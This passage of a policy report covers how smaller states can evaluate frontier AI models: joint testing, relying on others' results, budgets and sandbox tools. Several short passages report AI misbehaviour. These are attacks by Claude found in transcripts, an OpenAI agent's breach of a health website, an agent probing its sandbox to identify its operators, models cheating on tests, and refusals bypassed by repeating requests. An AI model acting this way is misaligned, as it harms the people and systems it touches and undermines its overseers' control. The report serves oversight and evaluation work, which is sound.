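Most of the settings had little effect on success. Rewording the instructions didn't help, and running ten attempts per task gave hardly more certainty than running five. When testers removed the tool for running Python code, the two models usually found another way to run it, but on Intercode one used 13 times as many tokens and the other 120 times as many. An agent without the right tools can therefore cost far more to test even if its score barely changes.

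Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Seah and colleagues cautioned that this might not hold for more capable models, and AISI's March 2026 study of models released up to November 2025 found success still rising at 50 million tokens. An institute that had adopted the July 2025 limit as its standard would have badly underestimated the capabilities of models released months later.

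Faults in the tests may also have changed the result. In one Intercode task, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of a faulty test environment in 13% of the higher-scoring model's failures and 40% of the other's. If all those attempts had succeeded, the models' Intercode scores would have risen to about 72% and 74%, reversing the ranking. This is unlikely, because the affected tasks could still be solved in other ways, but someone who saw only the scores could not have ruled it out.

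### What the members agreed in 2026

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement, most of them about honest reporting. They agreed that evaluators should state their aim before they start, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, check the quality of their results, describe each evaluation separately and report the uncertainty. Evaluators should also adjust a model's set-up to suit the purpose, consider different languages and cultures, and make the main findings understandable to non-specialists.

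The members left five questions open: what to share, whether every evaluation needs a risk model, what to put first when money is short, how strict a report template should be, and how to test a whole AI system and not just the model inside it. Several members have since written papers on these questions. According to ISED, the series includes papers from Canada, France, Singapore and the EU AI Office's safety unit.

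The Network's first best-practice guide followed in July, when members met in Seoul. Under the guide, an institute should divide its test questions into three groups: two to five questions for trying things out, 70% to 80% for adjusting the set-up, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the score it reports. It should also keep complete logs, including those of any model that graded the answers, and record which company hosted the model being tested. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, recommends the guide to organisations that assess models for governments and businesses.

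The guide covers only existing automated tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science left out agents, safeguards, tests of behaviour, uplift studies, the building of new tests and the interpretation of results. A health ministry worried about attacks on hospitals needs nearly all of these. The AI Security Institute says members plan to cover agents next.

### What a small member gains

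A member could contribute to the leak and fraud tests without owning a supercomputer or even running a model. Singapore ran the tests and sent out the results with instructions for judging them and a tool that calculated the scores. To cover one language, another member had to translate the tasks and read 312 records of agents at work. At ten minutes each, the reading would take one person 52 hours, or about a week and a half. In return, the country learned how two models behaved in its own language, which few commercial testers would have examined.

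Besides gaining a translation, Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks and the tools for them, which all the participants used. Some tasks involved M-Pesa, the mobile payment service that much of Kenya relies on, so the exercise tested agents on a kind of fraud that a British or American institute might not have thought of. Kenyan staff also helped to analyse the cyber results alongside experts from much larger institutes, which is useful training.

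Members don't have to employ every expert themselves. Australia drew on researchers from the national science agency's data unit, a university institute, a non-profit and two private firms, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The same five groups had helped with the second exercise, as the department reported in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

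The joint exercises can bring a small member to level 2 on this report's scale, where a state tests models that are already public. They don't give it access to unreleased models, so it has to rely on someone else's results to learn about a model before release.

### The case for relying on others' results

The argument for doing so is simple:

1. A model is the same wherever people use it.
2. Testing it well is expensive.
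3. One good test can therefore serve every country.

If this is right, a small state should leave testing to AISI or CAISI and spend its money on protecting its hospitals.

For many dangerous skills, a model is about as capable in one country as in another. A model that can take over an ordinary corporate network in a British test can do the same to a similar network in Nairobi, and a recipe for a toxic chemical works in any country.

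It is less true of safeguards, which vary with the language, as the exercises showed. They also have to fit local law. One prompt in the second exercise was meant to be an illegal request involving the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian annotators pointed out that this had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was harmless there. Companies that host a model may run it with different capabilities, for instance because they compress it to save money, so a result from the developer's own servers may not apply to the copy that a ministry rents locally.

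Infrastructure also varies between countries. The people who translated the Kenyan tasks into Hindi replaced M-Pesa with an Indian payment service, because an Indian user would not have M-Pesa. Changing the name is easy in a test with imitation tools, but a cyber test would have to reproduce the software itself. A foreign institute is unlikely to build a copy of another country's payment system or hospital records unless asked.

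Most of the expense of testing comes from building the tests. In the estimates for a single round of cyber tests, the human baselines and one realistic network cost about $269,000 to $897,000, or $27,000 to $90,000 each if split between ten members. Running the finished tests on one more model and reading the transcripts costs about $22,000 to $57,000. So cost is a stronger reason to share tests than to accept someone else's results without checking them.

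Sharing tests also has risks. If all ten members use a task with the wrong file name, they will all get the same wrong answer and may take their agreement as confirmation. Each additional holder of the questions also makes a leak more likely.

One good test can serve every country, but only if the tester releases the results in time, the tester has no reason to hold back awkward ones, and readers can understand them.

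### Secrecy, interests and delay

METR's work on Anthropic shows how much the public version of a safety report can leave out. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used Anthropic's internal version of the report to assess, for METR, the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm rather than because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

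After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A government that read only the public report would have reached the same conclusion about the overall risk as they did, but would have trusted the monitoring too much. That could matter later, because monitoring becomes more important once models are capable of serious harm.

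The reviewers saw no evidence beyond the internal report, and Anthropic could veto or redact their review, although it removed nothing. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the company also provided extensive other private data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The two reviews cover different risks, so the extra access may not explain why the second was more critical.

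Governments also keep some of their work private. Other members of the Network may see little more of CAISI's and AISI's private work than the public does.

A tester's interests can also affect which results it publishes. NIST states that CAISI takes part in the Network to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests". CAISI's measurements may still be right, and others can easily check its findings about Chinese open-weight models because anyone can download the models. But a country choosing between an American and a Chinese model for its hospitals would find much more about the Chinese model's faults in CAISI's recent reports. Britain also has interests, since it wants to attract AI companies and depends on their goodwill for access.

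Joint tests are also slow, because members have to agree on tasks, translate them and compare their judgements. The Network dates its second exercise to February 2025 and the full evaluation report to June. Both models tested had come out in 2024, so the findings were useful for improving methods but too late to influence a release. A single institute can be much faster. AISI published its results on Claude Mythos Preview within a week. For an urgent warning, a small state will therefore depend on one large institute, which keeps some information secret and has its own interests.

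### Reading a report critically

Even a published result takes skill to use. In the third exercise, members varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. In the detailed analysis, Model E got worse at high temperatures, with Intercode scores falling by about 39% between the lowest setting and the highest, while Model F was hardly affected. The same report's list of key findings swaps the two models, and UK AISI repeats the mistake in its summary, so an engineer who relied on the summary would have adjusted the wrong model.

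The mistake did little harm, since the models are anonymous and the general advice to tune the settings for each model is still sound. But nine governments put their names to the report, which still contains the error, and noticing it required reading the chapter behind the summary. Reading the Farsi result correctly took more skill, because the number was right but the obvious interpretation of it was wrong.

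Reports also change. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it published two versions of its review because it expected the company to revise the public text. An appendix explains how the versions differ. A ministry that used only the first version might have based its advice on a passage that no longer existed.

A state that relies on other people's reports therefore still needs at least a few people who have run evaluations themselves. Someone who has never seen an agent fail because of a missing file is unlikely to suspect that cause when reading about a failed task.

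### Replication, transcripts and joint teams

The usual scientific remedy is for a second institute to repeat the test. This works well for open-weight models and for closed models after release. The Network has begun doing this, with repeats by Australia and Japan. A replication is most useful if the second institute writes some of its own tasks, because repeating a faulty task will reproduce the faulty result.

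Small replications prove little, however. If one institute sees a model finish a cyber range in 3 of 10 attempts and another sees 6 of 10, chance could easily explain the difference. Each institute needs about 40 attempts to reliably distinguish a true success rate of 30% from one of 60%. A second institute also usually can't repeat the test before release, because it has no access to the model.

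Sharing the raw transcripts avoids that problem. A reader without access to the model can still see that it ran out of tokens, copied an answer or searched for a file that didn't exist. Checking a sample is also quick. If a fault affects 5% of the runs, 59 randomly chosen transcripts have a 95% chance of including at least one example, and reading them takes about 15 hours at 15 minutes each.

Preparing transcripts for an outsider can expose mistakes. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three attacks by Claude, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company discovered in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, that its search had missed a set of runs with internet access, which included a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million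 transcripts and found no others as serious.

Transcripts of dangerous tests are hard to share because they contain both the questions and any attack that worked. An institute could remove the sensitive parts, but readers wouldn't know what they were missing. METR has partly addressed this problem by disclosing whether redactions matter to its conclusions. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the use of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. In its November review of Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose whether the company had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on it. The Network could adopt the same rule for results its members share. This would cost almost nothing, and a health ministry would at least know when a reassuring summary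 rested on evidence it couldn't see.

Joint teams go further by letting a small state's staff see the evidence for themselves. AISI hires foreigners for technical work, so a Kenyan engineer could in principle spend a few months in London while AISI tests new models. She could bring a test based on Kenya's payment and hospital systems, run it on an unreleased model and check the transcripts. She would also return with experience she couldn't get from a guide.

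This wouldn't work for classified tests, because the visitor couldn't get a clearance in time. The developer would also have to agree to her access and decide what she could tell her government. It has some reason to agree, since one more tester on AISI's secure systems is a smaller risk than a separate access agreement with another country. If the developer barred her from reporting anything until the model's release, Kenya would get no early warning, but it would have results about its own hospitals that day.

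## Smaller states: their institutes and a worked budget

An engineer returning from a placement at AISI needs a unit to work in at home, and in many countries that unit is small or doesn't exist. Such a unit need not be expensive. On the assumptions set out below, a unit of five that judges other people's tests would cost about $1.2 million a year, and a unit of 20 that also tests released models would cost about $5.7 million. Neither unit would have access to models before their release.

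### Seven smaller institutes

The smaller members of the International Network publish much more about their methods than about their resources. The table is current as of early December 2026. "Unclear" marks items without a clear public figure or statement.

| Country | Host body and start | Annual budget | Technical staff | Computing | Agreement with a developer | Speciality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
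| Canada | Industry department (ISED), 2024 | C$10 million, averaged over five years | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | What evaluators should report and share |
| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026 | A$3.5 million in 2025–26, then about A$8.8 million | Unclear; one of four teams runs tests | In-house system, size unclear | Anthropic, April 2026, no promise of early access | Advice to regulators, tracking of harms |
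| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency, 2024 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Anthropic, with some early access | Guidance on red-teaming |
| South Korea | ETRI, a state research institute, 2024 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Tests of agents in Korean |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University, 2024 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Tests across languages |
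| France | INESIA, a group of existing state bodies, 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Choosing tests on a tight budget |
| Kenya | Apparently the ICT ministry; in the Network since 2024 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Mobile-money fraud, Kiswahili |

The Canadian average comes from a total of 50 million dollars over five years. Dudley-Nicholson lists this total alongside the Australian and British figures in *AI on a budget*. The entry for Japan is based on Anthropic's statement that early access and technical exchanges with the American, British and Japanese institutes have helped those governments form an independent view of frontier AI.

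Even complete budgets would be hard to compare, because a university or state research institute can lend its AI safety unit researchers and machines that don't appear in the unit's budget. The American weapons laboratories do this for CAISI. France has taken such sharing furthest, since INESIA coordinates bodies that already had their own staff.

### Australia: a new branch in an industry department

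Australia announced its institute on 25 November 2025. Briefings to ministers, released as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), put its budget at A$29.8 million over the four years from 2025–26 and A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. Dudley-Nicholson reports that A$3.5 million of the four-year total was for the first year. The remaining A$26.3 million averages about A$8.8 million a year over the next three years, or roughly US$6.1 million at 70 US cents to the Australian dollar. The budget then falls by a tenth from that average in 2029–30, before adjusting for inflation.

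The institute is a branch of the department and has four teams. One tests models, while the others track emerging risks, advise government agencies, and manage relations with regulators. If the teams share the money equally, the testing team gets about US$1.5 million a year. That would pay for about seven engineers at British rates, with nothing left for tokens.

Those engineers are hard to find. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources advertised for people with about five years' experience of training, tuning, evaluating or operating advanced AI models for senior posts, and about three for junior ones. Anyone with five years' experience in early 2026 had started before ChatGPT was released. Recruits also join on ordinary public service terms, whereas AISI has a special allowance and an exemption from the usual hiring rules.

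The Department of Industry, Science and Resources planned to have in-house testing of frontier models working by 30 April 2026. On 25 May, its *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) still described the institute as "currently being established". So a rich country with a budget, a host department and free software took at least six months to set up a small institute.

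At a committee hearing, independent senator David Pocock objected to the modest funding. Industry minister Tim Ayres called the sum a "substantial investment" and said the institute would become stronger over time. Dudley-Nicholson puts AISI's budget at A$120 million a year, 34 times Australia's first-year figure and about 14 times the later one. Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* proposes up to A$100 million a year, partly on the ground that AI safety is a growing industry in which Australia could lead. That would pay for a different kind of institute, one that could test unreleased models if developers supplied them.

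Developers haven't clearly promised Australia access to unreleased models. Anthropic signed an agreement with the Australian government on 1 April 2026 and described it as a commitment to share findings with the country's institute and take part in joint evaluations, much as it does in the United States, Britain and Japan. The *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations", but it has no legal effect and doesn't mention access to unreleased models. It devotes more space to data centres, energy, start-ups and skills than to safety. Early access may follow, but Australian officials have no clause to cite in asking for it.

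Australia's AI Safety Institute lists the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, among its technical partners. The Directorate knows how attackers break into Australian networks, so the institute could use classified knowledge to test released models, an advantage that many small states lack.

The institute has no statutory powers, and until late 2026 the government planned nothing stronger. On 10 November, it announced an AI safety regulator in response to an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian health department website in June, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) adds that the regulator would enforce standards on every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. The regulator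 will need people who can tell whether a model meets those standards, and the institute's testing team is the obvious place to find them.

### Kenya: local knowledge on an unknown budget

The budget, staff and computing of Kenya's institute are unclear. It is best known for the M-Pesa fraud tasks it wrote for the 2025 joint test of AI agents.

Those tasks suggest work that a Kenyan unit could do better than AISI. A useful next test would give an agent a trader's phone account and a stream of messages in Kiswahili, English and the mixture of the two that people write, with a few fraudulent payment requests among them. Kenyan staff could write that test in weeks, whereas a British team would first have to learn what an ordinary message looks like.

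A small unit could also study the security of government systems. In July 2023 a cyberattack disrupted eCitizen, the portal for thousands of Kenyan public services, and affected mobile-money payments. The unit could build a simplified copy of such a portal and test whether downloadable models can break into it. As a national body, it could ask the engineers who run the real portal for the help this would require, which a foreign institute generally can't do.

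The difficulty is keeping staff, because a Kenyan engineer who can build that copy and run agents against it can also work remotely for a foreign company at several times the local salary. International projects help train such engineers but also make them more visible to employers abroad. Kenya would probably do better with a unit attached to a university or the national cybersecurity team, where staff have colleagues and a career path, than with four isolated specialists in a ministry.

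### What a state can test without permission

A state can test two kinds of model without negotiating access. It can pay to use a released closed model as any customer would, or download an open-weight model and run it on its own or rented machines.

Ordinary use of the models is cheap. *Beyond Success Rate*, the independent comparison of security agents, gave each of several models three attempts at 39 public hacking challenges. For most models, this cost $30 to $95 each. Testing a dozen models a year this way would cost about $1,100, which is less than the flights to one Network meeting.

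The hacking results can mislead badly, though. Claude Fable 5 refused on all 117 attempts before taking any action and scored zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused on 106 of its 117 and scored 9.4%. On the defensive log-searching exercise, Fable 5 earned 88% of the points and Sol 91%. The hacking scores measured the models' safeguards, and only against someone who makes no effort to get around them. A ministry that saw only those scores might conclude that two very capable models were harmless.

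Paid use also depends partly on permission. Developers' terms generally forbid attempts to produce malicious code, so a company can close the account of an institute that seriously tests its safeguards. OpenAI has tiers of verified accounts with access to more cyber-capable models, but it decides who qualifies. An export ban like the American one in June 2026 can also end access overnight.

None of this applies to an open-weight model once the state has a copy. UK AISI's July 2026 comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found that safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but repeating the request a few times overcame the refusal. A state can also repeat a test years later on exactly the same version.

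Running the largest ones takes a server with several AI chips. A model with 750 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 750 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight chips of 141 gigabytes each has 1,128 gigabytes in total, which fits the model and leaves some room for the text being processed. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, that server costs $24 an hour, or about $210,000 for a whole year.

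Many states won't need to rent a server all year, because hosting companies sell access to open-weight models by the token. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a cyber range costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The annual rent of one server would pay for more than 4,500 runs with GLM-5.2. Renting a server makes sense mainly for tests that must be kept secret and for retraining models.

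### What the lag tells a state

A state that relies on open-weight models learns about new abilities late, and AISI's comparison suggests a delay of about four to seven months. On 70 narrow cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. This held at all four difficulty levels, from technically minded novice to expert. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, the 32-step corporate network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

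Suppose a closed model that can take over a typical hospital network comes out in January. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, one that can do the same appears between May and August. A unit that downloads it at once and needs a month for testing will know about the capability by September at the latest. The lag therefore limits the state's delay in finding out to about five to eight months.

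Criminals who want a model that no company can monitor or switch off are waiting for the same release, so the state learns what the model can do at about the same time as they do, or a month later. That leaves almost no time to warn its hospitals. The lag between closed and open models gives a government time to prepare only if it already knows what the closed models can do, from its own early access or from someone else's report. A small state therefore gains more from reading AISI's results in January than from repeating the test in August.

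The real delay could exceed eight months for several reasons. AISI's figures describe open-weight models that caught up with closed models released by February 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever measured, and AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. In a joint British and American test published by CAISI (2026), Kimi K3, released in July, still performed significantly below the most recent frontier models. This shows that the gap hadn't yet closed, but only about three months had passed since the April jumps, so it doesn't show that the lag had grown.

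The delay may also be longer than AISI's count, which starts the day a closed model is released, because the developer may have had the model for months by then. If a company finishes a model two months before release, the ability may exist for seven to ten months before the small state can measure it. Anyone who steals the model or gets past its safeguards can use it throughout that time.

The figure is also limited to cybersecurity, the only field AISI measured. In biology, an open-weight model could be a year behind or hardly behind at all. Even within cybersecurity, the figure compares averages, so a ministry worried about one kind of attack may find that open-weight models acquired the relevant skill earlier than the figure suggests. The seven-month figure comes from a small number of test networks, and AISI treats it as weaker evidence than the four-month one.

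Finally, the inference depends on companies choosing to publish their best models. Chinese developers made the leading published models in AISI's comparison. If they stopped publishing, or if their government stopped them, the lag would grow by a month every month, and a state with no other source would not know what the unpublished models could do.

### Three annual budgets

The three budgets below are estimates in US dollars at 2026 prices, for a country where skilled staff cost about as much as in Britain. A technical employee costs $190,000 a year and any other employee $110,000, including pension and payroll tax. Offices and ordinary equipment add 15% to the staff bill. A test run costs $10, AISI's average for its cyber tasks in March 2026, so a full set of 780 runs costs $7,800. Each rented server costs $210,000 a year.

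| Item | 5 people | 20 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | $0.87 million | $3.40 million | $16.6 million |
| Offices, equipment and security | $0.13 million | $0.51 million | $5.5 million |
| Test runs and other tokens | $0.02 million | $0.47 million | $4.7 million |
| Rented hardware | None | $0.42 million | $4.2 million |
| Contracts | $0.15 million | $0.90 million | $10.2 million |
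| Total | $1.17 million | $5.70 million | $41.2 million |

The five-person unit has four technical staff and one official who deals with ministries. Its $20,000 for tokens would let it repeat a tenth of a published cyber test on 25 released models. The $150,000 for contracts buys a few weeks each from a biologist, a chemist and a translator. The unit can tell the health ministry whether AISI's latest result is likely to apply to the country's hospitals, which parts of the report to distrust and what to ask AISI. It can't build a copy of a hospital network or cover several subjects in depth. If two of the technical staff resigned, it would lose half its technical capacity.

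With 20 people, 15 of them technical, a unit can produce its own results. The budget assumes that it runs five sets of tests on each of 12 models a year and rents two servers for work that has to stay private. The budget for contracts covers one realistic network at about $500,000, human baselines at $75,000 and outside specialists at $325,000. The unit can test whether models already on sale or free to download can break into a replica of the country's hospital networks, and whether safeguards hold in the national language. It can't test unreleased models, or closed models with their safeguards removed. An uplift study would cost about $306,000, nearly all the money for outside specialists.

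The 100-person institute has 70 technical staff and plans ten sets of tests on each of 15 models a year. It gives each technical employee $50,000 of tokens for research, rents 20 servers and spends an extra $3 million on secure rooms and vetting. Its contract budget pays for four uplift trials and six realistic networks, plus $6 million for laboratories, specialist firms and grants. It could start testing in several subjects at once on the day it received a model, and some of its staff could use classified information. It still couldn't force a developer to provide the model, as AISI found in September 2026.

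The largest budget comes to $412,000 per person, close to the $454,000 implied by IFP's plan for an equipped CAISI. German proposals are higher. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports suggestions of €60 million to €75 million a year for the institute that Germany decided on 8 June 2026 to create.

The assumptions about the cost of technical staff and of test runs matter most. If technical staff cost twice as much, the unit of 20 needs another $2.85 million, which raises its budget by half. If the average test run costs $100 instead of $10, it needs another $4.2 million, and computing overtakes staff as the largest expense. Frontier models could push the price of a run that high within a few years. This would barely affect the budget of the unit of five, so that unit is the safest of the three to commit to long term.

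If a technical employee in Kenya costs $50,000 and anyone else $30,000, the unit of 20 would cost about $2.8 million, half the figure at British wages. Token prices and server rents don't fall with local wages, so computing would rise from 16% of the total to 31%. A discount from a developer or free time on a partner's machines would therefore save Kenya a larger share of its budget than it would save Australia.

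Germany's experience suggests that approving even the largest budget isn't enough. A federal rule there generally stops publicly funded bodies from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. Pralle and colleagues recommend setting up the institute as a state-owned company exempt from this rule, modelled on SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation. SPRIND can also spend 30% of its yearly allocation after the financial year ends, which would help an institute that can't know when developers will release their models. For now Germany has a "virtual" institute staffed by existing employees of its cybersecurity agency and its network regulator. That was quick to arrange, but Pralle and colleagues worry that developers will be wary of sharing secrets with people who work for regulators.

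### What help from others takes off the bill

A small unit can save money most easily on software. AISI's Inspect, free since 2024, sets up tests, runs them and records the results. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, abandoned its own system after trying Inspect for three months, because Inspect had features "which would take us months to build ourselves", according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*.

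The playbook, which AISI released in June 2026, covers the machinery around the tests. It has five parts:

- Evaluate: the testing software itself
- Isolate: sealed environments, or sandboxes, for running untrusted code
- Connect: a layer between researchers and developers' models that records use and controls spending
- Run: the computers, data and tools that researchers work with
- Scale: running the largest open-weight models on a supercomputer

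AISI explains how it built each part and links to any code it has published. If these resources let a new unit use one engineer for a year instead of four, they save it about $570,000, a tenth of the 20-person budget. They matter more to a unit of five, which could hardly exist without them.

Sandbox software is free, but using it safely takes judgement. The AI Security Institute (AISI) helped even CAISI, METR and Apollo adopt its sandbox tools. In April 2026 AISI described placing an AI agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite the precautions, the agent identified the organisation, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. A ministry that installs the same tools hastily is likely to leave more clues than AISI did, and may also leave a way for an agent to escape the sandbox.

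*Beyond Success Rate* found that several models could answer many questions in its public defensive exercise without looking at the evidence, presumably because the answers were in their training data. So besides the ready-made tests, a unit needs some private ones, which it has to write itself or pay someone else to write.

Private evaluators are good value for subjects that a unit needs only occasionally. Three full-time specialists in biology, chemistry and nuclear materials would cost $570,000 a year before overheads, while a contract might buy six weeks of each specialist's time for about $100,000 in total, even at 1.5 times their salary rate. METR and Apollo both build their evaluations on Inspect, so a client that uses it should be able to rerun their tests and read the logs without learning new software. But such firms may also work for the developers whose models they test. They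 too are short of good people, and a small state will not be their most important customer in the week of a major release.

Pooling can save more. If five neighbouring countries shared a unit of 20, each would pay $1.14 million a year, slightly less than the cost of a unit of five. Adding two engineers in each capital to read the results and bring local problems to the shared unit raises each country's cost to about $1.6 million. The partners would have to agree on whose hospital network to copy first and which secrets to share. Countries with a common language or payment system would find this easier because they could use the same test.

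Bilateral pacts save states little money directly. The British and Australian institutes agreed on 25 May 2026 to share information on frontier capabilities, work together on methods and exchange research findings, and they may also exchange staff, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Britain and Germany followed on 30 June with a statement covering best practice, research priorities and exchanges of expertise, which the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce published as *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*. The Japanese and British institutes plan to work more closely on evaluation under the UK government's *UK-Japan Frontier Technology Partnership*. France and Germany announced their own partnership in July, according to MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026).

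The published terms of the Australian and German pacts with Britain do not promise any particular finding, private test or unreleased model, so the pacts' value depends on what the partners do next. If AISI lent Australia one realistic network with its human baselines, that would be worth roughly $270,000 to $900,000. A six-month placement for one Australian engineer would cost about $110,000 in pay and overheads, plus rent in London, and the engineer could learn skills that the department had trouble finding in any applicant. Under either arrangement, the partner would still depend on AISI. When AISI lost early access in September, Australia and Germany also lost any early warning they might have had from it.

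Even after these savings, a unit still has to employ someone who can get a model to perform at its best, and someone who can read a long transcript and notice that the model cheated or ran out of tokens. It needs an engineer who can keep a dangerous agent contained. It also needs people who know how the country's hospitals and payment systems work, and no foreign partner can supply them. In a unit of five, one person may have to do two of these jobs.

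### Is a unit of five a waste of money?

A finance ministry might reasonably think so. Five people can't keep up with a frontier that changes every few weeks. AISI publishes many of its results for free, and $1.2 million a year would pay for a lot of overdue maintenance on hospital computers, which would be useful regardless of what the models turned out to be capable of.

A state that relies on free results still needs someone who understands them. An official who took Fable 5's zero at face value might let hospitals postpone their repairs, while an engineer who had run such tests would look at the refusals first. The same engineer would know that a four-month lag on narrow cyber tasks doesn't guarantee four months of safety, and could tell a minister which hospital repairs were urgent. Pralle and colleagues note that until Germany builds its own capacity, it will depend substantially on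 what foreign institutes choose to share. A country with no capacity at all is worse off, because it can't tell when those institutes have left something out and has nobody to send on a staff exchange.

The objection does hold against a unit that tries to be a small AISI. Five people who spend their year running public hacking challenges on every new model will produce a worse version of a table that others already publish. The objection also holds if no ministry is prepared to act on the unit's advice, because even the best reading of a report would then have no effect.

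A very small state can also start with fewer than five staff. Two experienced engineers inside its cybersecurity agency would cost about $440,000 a year, including overheads. They would have colleagues and probably security clearances, and they would already know which hospitals had not installed the latest security updates.
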